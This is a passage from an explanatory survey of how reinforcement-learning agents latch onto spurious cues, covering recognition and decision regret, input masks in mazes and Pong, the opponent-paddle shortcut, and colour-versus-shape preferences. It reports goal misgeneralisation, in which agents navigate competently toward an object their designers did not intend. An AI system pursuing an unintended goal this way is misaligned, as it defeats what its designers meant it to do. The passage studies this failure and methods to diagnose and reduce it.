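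This comparison also helps break down the recognition part of HideDoor's loss. HideDoor still lost 0.607 after its decision policy was retrained on the grey mazes. An agent trained from scratch on the same observations loses about 0.28, so missing information can account for less than half of HideDoor's remaining loss. The rest may come from an encoder that was tuned to colour during training and encoded grey mazes in a way that was difficult to use, or from retraining that stopped short of the best decision policy. Recognition regret is defined using the best possible decision policy, but an experiment can only measure the best one that PPO finds.

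### How secure the labels are

Hüyük and colleagues label Identity over-specific, HideDoor under-specific and OneHot extremely over-specific. The label for OneHot doesn't fit their definition, which says an over-specific representation should have a large decision part and a relatively small recognition part. OneHot's recognition part (0.536) is larger than its decision part (0.432).

Five runs are too few to settle the matter in either direction. The two parts add up to the total in every run, so the published standard deviations are enough to work out how uncertain the difference between them is:

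Var(recognition − decision) = 2 Var(recognition) + 2 Var(decision) − Var(total)

Taking the square root and dividing by √5 gives the standard error of the mean difference.

| Agent | Recognition minus decision | Standard error | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | −0.38 | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| HideDoor | 0.38 | 0.19 | 2.0 |
| Blind | 0.23 | 0.04 | 6.1 |
| OneHot | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.4 |

With five runs, the ratio must exceed about 2.8 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only Blind's does. The figures for OneHot are compatible with either label, and even Identity, the paper's main example of over-specificity, is in doubt. Its recognition part has a mean of 0.264 and a standard deviation of 0.388, which suggests that retraining the decision policy repaired the agent in most runs and did little in one or two others. The totals are much more reliable, and they show clearly that Identity,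 HideDoor and OneHot fail on grey mazes and that HideColors does not.

OneHot in particular may cause trouble because its encoder processes grey doors with weights that are still random. The encoder probably scrambles the information about these doors without losing it. A decision policy with unlimited training might learn to unscramble it, and the loss would then count as a decision part. With limited training, some of the loss counts as a recognition part instead.

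The split also doesn't show which cue the Identity agent used in training. It may have used the door's position and been confused by the new colour, or it may have relied on the colour and been unable to choose without it. A large decision part shows that the encoder kept enough information to solve the grey mazes, but not that the original decision policy ever used it. A direct test would put the two cues in conflict, for instance by placing a blue door at the north end. An agent that headed south would be following the colour. The published results don't include rewards for such mazes, though Hüyük and colleagues did use them to examine the encoders.

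### Similarity matrices

They combined the three door positions with the four colours to make twelve mazes. Three of these occur in training and three at test, and the other six pair a door with the wrong colour. For each agent, they compared the representations it produced while solving one maze with those it produced while solving another. They used the average Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. A small distance means that the encoder treats the mazes as similar. The results form a 12 × 12 grid with one row and one column per maze, so the diagonal compares each maze with itself. Smaller grids average the results by colour and by door position.

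Identity's grid shows high similarity mainly along the diagonal. Its encoder represents a north door in red and a north door in green as largely unrelated, and the grey mazes resemble the others least. This fits the idea of an over-specific representation, in which the decision policy has to learn each maze separately and has learned nothing it can apply to a new one. The pattern is even stronger for OneHot. For HideColors, mazes with the same door position are the same whatever their colour, and for HideDoor, mazes differ only if their colours do.

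The grids for HideColors and HideDoor mostly follow from what the filters do. The Identity and OneHot grids are more informative, because nothing in the input forces the encoder to separate red and green mazes or to treat them alike. They are better evidence for the over-specific label than the regret figures are, because they show directly that colour changes the representation.

Distance is still an indirect measure, because two representations can be far apart and lead to the same action, or close together and lead to different ones. A grid of distances shows which features reach the decision policy, but the policy may not use all of them.

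### A smaller representation

If the Identity agent fails because its representation holds too much information, an obvious remedy is to shrink the representation. Hüyük and colleagues tried this by reducing the encoder's last layer in stages from its usual 64 channels, which produce 64 numbers for a MiniGrid view, to a single channel. Training became unstable with very small representations, so they ran every size ten times instead of five.

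As hoped, the decision part of the loss fell as the representation shrank, but the recognition part rose and the total did not improve. Shrinking the representation had made it under-specific instead of over-specific. The smaller encoders dropped the detail that had disrupted the decision policy, but they also lost the door's position while keeping the colour.

This happens because an encoder with little room must discard something, and in the training mazes it can discard either colour or door position without losing reward. Unlike a size limit, which only restricts the amount of information, a pre-filter such as HideColors controls which information gets through.

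The recognition part rose only slightly until the representation had shrunk to 16 channels. Hüyük and colleagues therefore suggest using 16 channels, which they consider enough to hold everything the task needs, and then dealing with the irrelevant features separately. For over-specific representations in general, they recommend algorithms that learn to ignore irrelevant variation, such as the method of Sonar and colleagues.

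That method might not help in this maze. It accepts any representation on which a single policy is optimal for every training colour. A representation that holds only the colour meets that condition, because the rule "north for red, centre for green, south for blue" is optimal in all three cases. To rule out that representation, the training set would need at least one colour that appears with more than one door position, so that following the colour sometimes leads to the wrong door.

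## A frame counter and the opponent's paddle in Pong

In the three-maze experiment, the colour of the key and door was both spurious and irrelevant, so a single filter could deal with both problems. Hüyük and colleagues separated these problems in the video game Pong. They added a clock as the spurious feature and abstract images as the irrelevant one, then hid them in different combinations. Pong already contains another misleading cue, because the computer's paddle follows the ball and an agent can learn to follow that paddle instead.

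### A planted clock

In Pong, two paddles at opposite edges of the screen knock a ball back and forth, and a side scores when the ball gets past the other side's paddle. The agent moves the right paddle and the computer moves the left. In the usual research version, the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of taking the new one. Hüyük and colleagues switched this off and ended each episode after the first point. The same sequence of actions then always produced the same rally, so an agent could win by pressing the right buttons at the right times without looking at the ball.

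They drew the clock as a progress bar, a white line along the top of the screen that grows by one pixel per frame. Next to the game screen they placed a second image, which they call a distraction. A fixed network with random weights generates it from four numbers: the ball's horizontal and vertical positions and the heights of the two paddles. They chose the weights so that no information is lost, so the distraction contains everything the game screen does, but in a code the agent has to learn. Each episode uses one of two such networks, picked at random.

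Hüyük and colleagues call the distraction an irrelevant feature, but it is arguably spurious too. An agent can earn the full reward in training by learning to read the ball's position from it, but will make mistakes once a different network generates the image. The distraction works like the level-specific part of the observation in Song and colleagues' model.

Four agents received the same frames through different masks.

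| Agent | Game screen | Frame counter | Distraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | visible | visible | visible |
| NoCounter | visible | hidden | visible |
| JustGameField | visible | hidden | hidden |
| JustCounter | hidden | visible | hidden |

All four agents received the latest four frames at once, so those with the game screen could tell which way the ball was moving. Hüyük and colleagues trained each agent five times with PPO, for 50,000 steps, and ran two tests. In the first, the game ran for between 1 and 21 steps before the agent could act, while the counter stayed at zero. In the second, two new networks generated the distractions.

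The table gives mean regrets. The brackets show the recognition part, which remains after retraining the decision policy, and the decision part, which retraining removes.

| Agent | Training regret | New starting states | New distractions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | 0.001 | 0.655 (0.003 + 0.652) | 0.699 (0.002 + 0.696) |
| NoCounter | 0.001 | 0.001 (0.000 + 0.001) | 0.642 (0.001 + 0.641) |
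| JustGameField | 0.006 | 0.001 (0.001 + 0.000) | 0.006 (0.001 + 0.005) |
| JustCounter | 0.023 | 0.954 (0.737 + 0.217) | 0.023 (0.002 + 0.021) |

Each episode is a single point, which the agent wins or loses. Regret is on the same scale as in the mazes, so a regret of 0.655 means the agent lost about two-thirds of its points.

### One failure cured, one left

With the counter visible, the agent lost most of its points from new starting states. Hiding the counter fixed this first failure almost completely but had little effect on the second. Regret on new distractions fell from 0.699 to 0.642, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.20, so there may have been no change.

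Both agents could always see the game screen, which contained everything they needed and looked the same in training and testing. They still failed when something beside the screen changed. Only JustGameField, which hides both the counter and the distraction, passed both tests.

The success of JustGameField and JustCounter with new distractions follows from their design, as with HideColors in the mazes. JustGameField's result on new starting states is more informative because the filter doesn't hide that change from the agent. An agent trained on one fixed game could cope with 21 new starts, probably because PPO picks actions partly at random during training, so the agent had already seen the ball in many different places.

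Identity and NoCounter have recognition parts close to zero, so their encoders still passed on enough information to win. In the second test, the new distractions also contain the full state of the game, so that information may not have come from the game screen. A retrained decision policy could have learned the new code instead.

The experiment also had no agent that saw the game screen and the counter without the distraction. Including one would show whether agents still use the counter when the ball's position is available only in its plain form.

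JustCounter, an agent that saw only a progress bar, won about 98% of its points in training. This is easier to explain than the scoreboard-only agent in Sonic, which managed 47 levels, because in Pong a single timetable of button presses is enough. Hüyük and colleagues also report a test score for their agent, which the Sonic experiment did not. JustCounter lost about 95% of its points from new starting states.

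### Why one clock is over-specific and the other under-specific

Because the tests differ, Hüyük and colleagues class an encoder that reads only the frame counter in Pong as under-specific, but the one that reads only the clock in the toy world of coloured digits as over-specific.

| | Elapsed time in the toy world | Frame counter in Pong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of a test episode | always state 1 | 1 to 21 steps late, at random |
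| Generalisation regret | 3.837 | 0.954 |
| Recognition part | 0 | 0.737 |
| Decision part | 3.837 | 0.217 |
| Label | over-specific | under-specific |

The two regrets are on different scales, so only their breakdowns can be compared. The toy world has a single new starting state, and one new timetable recovers the full reward. In Pong, each of the 21 starting states may need a different timetable, but the counter reads zero in all of them, so the agent can't tell which timetable to use.

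Retraining can at best give the Pong agent one timetable that works from as many starting states as possible. The results fit this account. The agent won about 5% of its points before retraining, or roughly one starting state in 21, and about a quarter afterwards.

This label is better supported than most of those in the maze experiment. The recognition part exceeds the decision part by 0.52, with a standard error of 0.14. The difference is 3.8 standard errors, above the 2.8 needed for significance with five runs. But if the test had always started exactly ten steps late, retraining would probably have restored this agent's performance too, and its encoder would have counted as over-specific.

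The label matters because it determines the remedy. For an under-specific representation, Hüyük and colleagues suggest extra training objectives that push the encoder to extract what the task needs. Someone following the toy clock's label would instead choose algorithms that ignore irrelevant variation, which would not help an encoder that contains no information about the digits.

### The cue that nobody planted

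The JustGameField filter, which Hüyük and colleagues describe as ideal, leaves the opponent's paddle in view. In Atari's Pong, the computer moves that paddle up and down to follow the ball. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle is therefore usually in about the right place to return the ball. Neither test could reveal this shortcut, because the opponent follows the ball just as closely from a new starting state.

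Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, came across the problem while building an exhibit in which visitors would play against a trained agent. They wrote their own version of Pong with two computer opponents. One always tracked the ball, as Atari's does, while the other tracked it only as it approached and otherwise moved at random.

Agents learned much faster against the opponent that always tracked the ball. After about 6,000 rounds of training they often reached the 21 points needed to win, while agents facing the part-time tracker never got beyond 15, even after 10,000 rounds. But when the successful agents played the part-time tracker or a human, they did no better than chance. Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the agents had been using the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was.

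The ball in their game was only two pixels wide, so the paddle was much easier to see. Widening the ball to six pixels produced their best agent, which could also compete with a human. This made the ball easier to use as a cue without removing the misleading cue from the paddle. However, it is unclear which opponent the agent trained against. If it was the part-time tracker, the shortcut was much weaker from the start.

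Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found the same shortcut in Atari's own Pong and described it as previously unknown. They designed their agents so that people can read how the agents make decisions. The agents receive a list of objects with properties such as position and size, instead of an image, and compute relations between the objects, such as distances. PPO trains a small network on these values, and a second algorithm converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

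In one Pong position, the tree chose its action by comparing the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then measured how closely the opponent follows the ball and found a correlation above 0.99. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) had earlier reported 0.84 from ten random games. The ball also flickers in Pong's graphics, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

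To check that agents relied on the opponent's paddle, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it play as before. Both their own agents and ordinary image-based ones fell to the level of random play. Earlier importance maps, similar to the saliency maps that pointed to the clock in Sonic, had not exposed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a good player might reasonably look at too, so they couldn't show whether an agent had learned a sound rule or a shortcut.

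### A lazy opponent

An agent might fail when an object is hidden simply because the screen looks different. A second test avoids this problem by changing the opponent's movement instead. *HackAtari* (2024) presents a library of modified Atari games, including a Pong variant with a "lazy enemy" that stops after returning the ball and moves again only when the agent has hit it. The opponent's paddle therefore gives no information about where the ball is heading while the ball travels towards the agent. When the ball travels back, the opponent defends as usual.

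Blüml and colleagues tested three kinds of image-based agent on this variant in 2025. DQN and C51 estimate how much reward each action will bring, while PPO adjusts the policy directly. Scores are the agent's points minus the opponent's, and range from −21 to 21. The table gives interquartile means (averages of the middle half of the results) for three trained agents of each kind. The last two columns show results when the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action.

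| Agent | Normal opponent | Lazy opponent | Normal, with repeats | Lazy, with repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 21.00 | 3.44 | 16.56 | −3.94 |
| C51 | 20.81 | 18.00 | 10.75 | 1.25 |
| PPO | 21.00 | −4.38 | 16.88 | −7.06 |

PPO went from winning every point against the normal opponent to losing more points than it won against the lazy one. Blüml and colleagues point out that in earlier work, agents trained on these variants scored as well as on the original, so the lazy opponent is not harder to beat. The loss must come from what the agents learned against the normal opponent.

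C51 lost less than three points in the version without repeated actions, so an agent that sees the whole screen can learn to play without depending much on the opponent's paddle. C51's advantage was smaller when the game repeated actions, but it still did better than the other two.

The repeats would also make a memorised timetable unreliable, because the same button presses no longer produce the same rally. They don't stop an agent from using Pong's other shortcut, following the opponent's paddle, because the game's program links that paddle to the ball.

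Researchers still use tests of this kind. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on 13 Atari games, including Pong, and evaluated them on HackAtari's variants. *JAXtari* (2026), a newer collection of modifiable games, adds a Pong opponent that moves at random, which should break the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball throughout the rally. Another variant fixes the score at zero.

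### How OCCAM builds its masks

The object-only masks that Blüml and colleagues tried on Atari games come from a general method called OCCAM (object-centric attention via masking). It starts from a list of boxes, one around each object on the screen. In their experiments the boxes came from OCAtari, a program that reads the positions of objects from the game's memory, so detection was nearly perfect. The method then builds a new image in one of four ways:

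```
function F(frame):
    boxes = one box per object, with its class where needed
    out = black image, or one black image per class for "planes"
    for each box b:
        object mask:  copy the original grey pixels inside b
        binary mask:  fill b with white
        class mask:   fill b with the shade assigned to b's class
        planes:       fill b with white in the image for b's class
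    return out
```

The agent receives the latest four results. An object mask preserves each object's appearance. The other three masks also recolour the input, because they give every object, or every object of one class, the same shade. All four masks are fixed rules; the section "Learning which inputs to hide" covers masks that the agent learns.

Blüml and colleagues trained PPO agents on the normal games and tested them on modified ones. In Boxing, they repainted the two fighters. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they painted all the cars black in one test and stopped them at the edge of the screen in another. Each cell gives the score on the normal game and then on the modified one.

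| Modification | Ordinary image | Object masks | Binary masks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boxing, fighters repainted | 96.3 → −2.4 | 97.1 → 76.8 | 98.6 → 96.2 |
| Freeway, cars painted black | 31.8 → 23.1 | 33.1 → 22.4 | 33.0 → 33.4 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31.8 → 7.3 | 33.1 → 0.0 | 33.0 → 0.0 |

Binary masks handle new colours well because they remove colour. Object masks, which keep colour, helped with new colours in Boxing but not in Freeway. When Freeway's cars stopped, the road was easy to cross, yet agents with either mask scored nothing, presumably because they had learned to respond to moving traffic and not to an empty road.

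A mask can also introduce a new weakness. In the maze game Amidar, one variant turns the enemies into pigs without changing how they behave. The score with planes fell from 526 to 108, probably because the pigs no longer went into the plane reserved for enemies. The score with binary masks was unaffected.

### A mask that keeps the misleading object

All four masks leave the opponent's paddle visible because it is an object, so an agent using any of them could still follow it. Blüml and colleagues nevertheless found that masked agents depended on it much less. They tested these agents against the lazy opponent and against an opponent hidden from the masked image by removing it from the list of objects. Square brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

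| Input | Normal | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent | Lazy, with repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary image | 21.00 | −4.38 [−11, 0] | not reported | −7.06 [−10, −4] |
| Object masks | 21.00 | 20.00 [20, 20] | 21.00 | 12.06 [10, 15] |
| Binary masks | 21.00 | 11.25 [−2, 20] | 21.00 | 11.56 [5, 16] |
| Class masks | 21.00 | 8.25 [3, 14] | 21.00 | 2.62 [−4, 9] |
| Planes | 21.00 | 12.44 [−1, 20] | 21.00 | 16.88 [16, 18] |
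| List of object properties | 21.00 | −21.00 [−21, −21] | −20.88 | −19.25 [−21, −16] |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* describes the hidden-opponent variant as only deleting the opponent from the list of objects. This would make no difference to an agent that sees the ordinary screen, which is probably why the score for the ordinary image is missing.

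The perfect scores against a hidden opponent are good evidence that the masked agents can play by the ball alone.

Unlike the hidden opponent, the lazy opponent has a visible paddle, which suggests the wrong position. If an agent with class masks ignored the paddle completely, it should have scored about the same against both opponents, but it scored 21 against the hidden one and 8.25 against the lazy one. It seems to use the ball when the paddle is hidden and to give the paddle some weight when both are visible. A lazy opponent may also return the ball from unfamiliar positions, so the shortcut may not explain the whole difference.

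The wide intervals for binary masks and planes suggest that some of the three agents trained with each mask learned the shortcut and others did not. The ranking also changed between tests, with object masks best in the main test and planes best when the game repeated actions. All four masks beat the ordinary image in both tests, which is fairly strong evidence that masks reduce reliance on the paddle, but three agents per mask are too few to show which is best.

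It is less clear why the masks help. Blüml and colleagues credit the combination of the focus on objects and the structure of the image-processing network, which builds its output from small patches of the screen and so favours relations between nearby objects. The ball bounces off the agent's own paddle, while the opponent is on the far side of the screen. The agent that receives a list of object properties has no such bias, because the height of the opponent's paddle is as easy to read from the list as the height of the ball.

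That explains why the list failed, but not why the ordinary image did. PPO with the ordinary image used the same kind of network, and its ball was just as close to its paddle. The mask must add something, and it has little to remove in Pong because the background is almost plain. C51 scored 18.00 with no mask, so masks aren't necessary to avoid most of the loss.

One possibility is that the masks make the ball easier to see. They set the background to black, which may increase the contrast, and three of them draw the ball as a solid box. Neuwirth and Riley had reported better play with a larger ball, which fits this idea. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for instance by giving a PPO agent ordinary images with a brighter ball.

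Blüml and colleagues present their result as a reply to the view, which they attribute to Delfosse and colleagues, that solving the Pong problem requires a symbolic description of the game. The scores show that an image-based agent can largely avoid the shortcut, but not that an object mask blocks it, because an agent can still use the same rule with masked input and some agents may have learned it.

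### Removing the opponent from the input

Delfosse and colleagues chose a more direct solution and deleted the opponent from their agents' list of objects. These agents could then play both normal Pong and the version with an invisible opponent. The two versions look the same to an agent that never receives the opponent's position, so the score on the normal game is the one that matters. In that game, agents with and without the opponent in their input both averaged between 17 and 18 points, compared with 14.6 for a human player.

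The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since Delfosse and colleagues also removed colours and some other properties they thought unnecessary. But it shows that an agent can win at Pong without knowing where its opponent is. They say it only has to hit the ball at a steep angle, because the computer's paddle has trouble reaching such shots.

Deleting the opponent ensures that the agent can't use the shortcut, which OCCAM can't guarantee, but someone must first identify the misleading object. Delfosse and colleagues could do so because they had a readable decision tree. OCCAM applies the same procedure to every game, so it doesn't need this step.

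Both methods depend on finding the objects. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with a less reliable detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. Agents that fed the list of objects to a neural network learned about as well as before in eight of nine games, including Pong. They did not test image masks, where a missed ball would vanish from the frame.

Deleting the opponent also works only because Pong's opponent is predictable. Against a player who guards some parts of the goal better than others, an agent would need to see the opponent to know where to aim. In Boxing, where the agent scores by landing punches, the same filter would hide the opponent it has to hit.

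## Colour against shape in maze agents

In Pong, an agent could succeed in training by lining up with either the ball or the opponent's paddle. When a filter leaves two usable cues in view, the training procedure determines which one the agent adopts. In several maze studies of how this happens, researchers train an agent to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, then have it choose between one object with the right colour and another with the right shape.

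### A yellow gem and a red line

The later work starts from a test by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then put it in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

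Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent still navigates competently but pursues something its designers did not intend. Here the training reward fits "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" equally well, so the agent can't learn from it which one the designers meant. The suggested remedies are more varied training or a network with different built-in tendencies. In another of their games, agents learned to run to the end of the level, where a coin always lay, instead of fetching the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The grey-key agents failed differently, because an unfamiliar colour disrupted their behaviour.

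The 89% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that neural networks prefer colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examined the images the agent received. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64, so in the largest mazes a square is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 mazes, the line vanished about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. If they vanished independently, the agent could see both objects in only about 40% of the mazes. Objects that remained were one to four coloured pixels in size, which is hardly enough to have a shape.

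### One image, three channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version. Each maze is 5 × 5 squares and has no dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colours and large enough for the shapes to stay visible. Training an agent took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

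Each agent was measured on how often it reached a given object first and how many steps it took. A trained agent needs about 4 steps, and a randomly moving one about 96. An agent heading straight for one object steps on the other first by accident about 20% of the time, so reaching an object first in 80% of mazes counts as a full preference for it.

In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line on textured backgrounds, and each was then tested in the same 1,000 new mazes. Most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, and a few had no preference. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, the agents preferred the gem, and some had trouble navigating the mazes at all.

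To a person, red and green are simply two colours that aren't yellow. A computer image, however, consists of three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue light, and yellow is full red plus full green:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow line (training goal) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
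| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

On a black background, an agent can find the yellow line using the red channel alone, the green channel alone, or both, and it earns the same reward in each case. The difference appears only in the test:

| Channel the agent uses | Red line against yellow gem | Green line against yellow gem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | both visible, the line has the familiar shape | only the gem is visible |
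| Green | only the gem is visible | both visible, the line has the familiar shape |
| Red and green | the gem matches in two channels, the line in one | the gem matches in two channels, the line in one |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the agents' apparent preference for colour or shape comes mostly from an arbitrary choice of colour channel. Shape still plays a part. An agent that uses only the green channel receives the green line and the yellow gem at the same brightness, so if it reliably picks the line, it must be responding to the line's form or size.

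In the first result, the red line attracted fewer agents than the green one, possibly because of the game's background textures. The colours of the nine textures are spread unevenly over the colour channels, which may make one channel a better guide than another. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

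These agents also chose directly between a red line and a green line. They split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. If the channel account is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because the red line is invisible in the green channel. The two preferences were correlated, with one accounting for 56% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.56). This supports the account well but leaves much of the variation unexplained. Agent-8894, for instance, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape as well as colour.

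Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain another result. Agents trained to reach a pure red line on a black background could detect it only in the red channel. A yellow line and a red gem are equally bright in that channel, so the agents should have chosen the line, whose shape was familiar, but about half chose the gem. These agents also seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they treated them as walls. A yellow line also appears in the green channel, so some agents may have avoided it for the same reason.

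### Why a rerun can reverse the preference

The 100 agents in each batch differed only in their random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. The seed determined the network's starting weights and the sequence of training mazes. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning*, an illustrated web version of the study, highlights two agents from the green-line test that both navigate well. Agent-3016 prefers the green line, and Agent-3472 prefers the yellow gem. As in the toy world of coloured digits, chance differences in training can produce either preference.

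To look for rarer outcomes, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Two agents treated a yellow line as equal to the white one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Only one agent, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated well. A search through so many measurements is bound to turn up something odd, but Agent-439's preference is not measurement noise, because each preference comes from 1,000 mazes and so has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

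A single trained agent is therefore weak evidence about which cue a task favours. The study may also exaggerate the role of colour channels, since photographs rarely contain colours confined to one channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expect agents in richer visual environments to show real preferences between colour and shape.

### What this means for recolouring

Ramanauskas and Şimşek recoloured the objects in the test mazes rather than filtering the agent's input, but their results show how a recolouring filter could go wrong. Grey, which looks neutral to a person, reaches a network as three equal numbers, and whether they stand out depends on the surrounding colours. A grey key is invisible against a floor of the same grey but shows up in all three channels against black. When the researchers replaced the black background with grey, every line became visible in all three channels, because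 a colour that lacks green leaves a dark mark in the green channel.

Converting the whole image to greyscale has a related weakness, because an agent can still tell the objects apart by their shades of grey. One common formula adds 29.9% of the red value, 58.7% of the green and 11.4% of the blue, so pure yellow becomes 226, green 150, red 76 and blue 29. To hide colour, a filter has to give all the objects exactly the same values in every channel, as HideColors did for keys and doors.

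Even a perfect recolouring would not guarantee that an agent learns shape. If a filter painted every line and gem the same grey, the agent could no longer tell them apart by colour. But each of these training mazes contained only one object, so the agent could earn the full reward by going to anything that wasn't part of the maze. To learn shape, it would need some training mazes that also contained a grey gem that gave no reward.

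### Coloured shapes in sequence

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the choice between colour and shape on a larger scale and asked how earlier training affects it. Their mazes have 8 × 8 squares, and the agent receives a 128 × 128 pixel image, so each object fills a 16 × 16 pixel block. There are 12 possible goals, each a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each step that does not reach it.

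Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each, for 3 million steps. They then trained a copy of each agent on each of the eight red and black goals for another 3 million steps, which gave 96 agents. A larger set of 298 agents includes some that trained with a distractor, a second object that gave no reward. To measure preferences, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They added a new colour and two new shapes for the tests, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs, and ran 100 episodes per pair.

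The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young used three-quarters of the object pairs to give every object a chess-style rating. Excluding near-ties, these ratings predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of the original yellow-gem result. Brown and Young point to earlier findings that image networks of this type favour shape, but object size probably matters too, since the original agent saw at most a few pixels per object. The cross attracted agents more than any other feature, and black attracted them least. The maze walls are also black, so an agent that headed for anything black would keep running into them.

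Agents kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue object and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and things with the first object's shape. If the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the preference for the new feature developed less. For example, an agent trained on a red object and then on a red cross learned to value the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of the stages mattered when the goals shared a feature, but had little effect otherwise.

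This could matter for a filter that researchers plan to remove later. If the filter hid colour during the first stage, the agent would have to rely on shape, and an established preference for shape might limit how much it learned about colour once the filter was off. Brown and Young did not test this.

### Predicting which feature wins

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone, without access to its network. They call the method latent policy gradients. It gives each object a value V, which is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. The probability that the agent reaches object A before object B is

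P(A) = exp(V_A) ÷ (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. The model simulates training by raising the value of the goal in small steps until it reaches a fixed level. The fitted level is 1.43, at which an agent would reach a lone goal in 81% of episodes.

The increase is divided between colour and shape according to a fitted table of strengths, K. For a goal with colour c and shape s, the colour's share is

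(K_cc + K_cs) ÷ (K_cc + 2K_cs + K_ss)

K_cc and K_ss measure how quickly the agent learns to value the colour and the shape, and K_cs measures how much learning about one spills over to the other. For a red cross, K_cc is 4.52, K_ss is 8.88 and K_cs is −0.41. The published table gives these shares:

| Training goal | Share of the increase for colour | Share for shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross | 33% | 67% |
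| Red diamond | 56% | 44% |
| Black cross | 13% | 87% |

The rule that agents prefer shape to colour has exceptions. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The process resembles the linear problem that Song and colleagues analysed, in which gradient descent divided the weight equally between equally strong cues. In the maze, the cues differ in strength, so the division is unequal.

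The model also accounts for the effect of earlier training. After training on a red diamond, an agent already values red, so the value it gives a red cross starts closer to the target and it has less to learn. With the published figures, the value of the cross shape rises by 0.99 during the second stage, compared with 1.90 when an agent trains on the red cross from scratch.

Distractors have a different effect because the simulated training also lowers the value of their features. A red distractor next to a red cross lowers the value of red, so the agent relies more on shape. Adding distractors can therefore teach an agent which cue to use without hiding anything.

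Brown and Young compared the model with simpler ones. The first two columns give the share of pairs, excluding near-ties, in which the model picked the right object. The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, so lower is better.

| Model | Correct, counting episodes that reached neither object | Correct, leaving those episodes out | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
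| Full model | 87.7% | 79.0% | 0.151 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 87.1% | 78.6% | 0.153 |
| Uses only the last stage | 77.3% | 71.7% | 0.204 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | – | – | 0.368 |

No model that gives each object a single rating per agent can achieve a loss below 0.092, so the full model gets nearly four-fifths of the way from blind guessing to that limit. These figures come from the agents Brown and Young used to fit the model, but the loss on held-out agents was almost the same, at 0.153. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the two-stage agents fairly well, with a loss of 0.185.

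Adding information about the first stage improves the model a lot, but adding which stage came first improves it very little. The order effects are real but account for a small part of the overall variation.

The main weakness is that Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed can reverse a preference, so a difference between two individual agents may be due to chance. The averages over many agents are more reliable, and the model could not have predicted so well if seeds had determined most of the preferences. The experiments also used only one type of network and one kind of maze.

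### Six copies of a dish

A cue can also gain influence just by appearing more than once in the input. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using a maze where a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese. In most training mazes the cheese lies on a dish, so going to the dish works just as well. In the test mazes the cheese and the dish are usually in different places, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches either.

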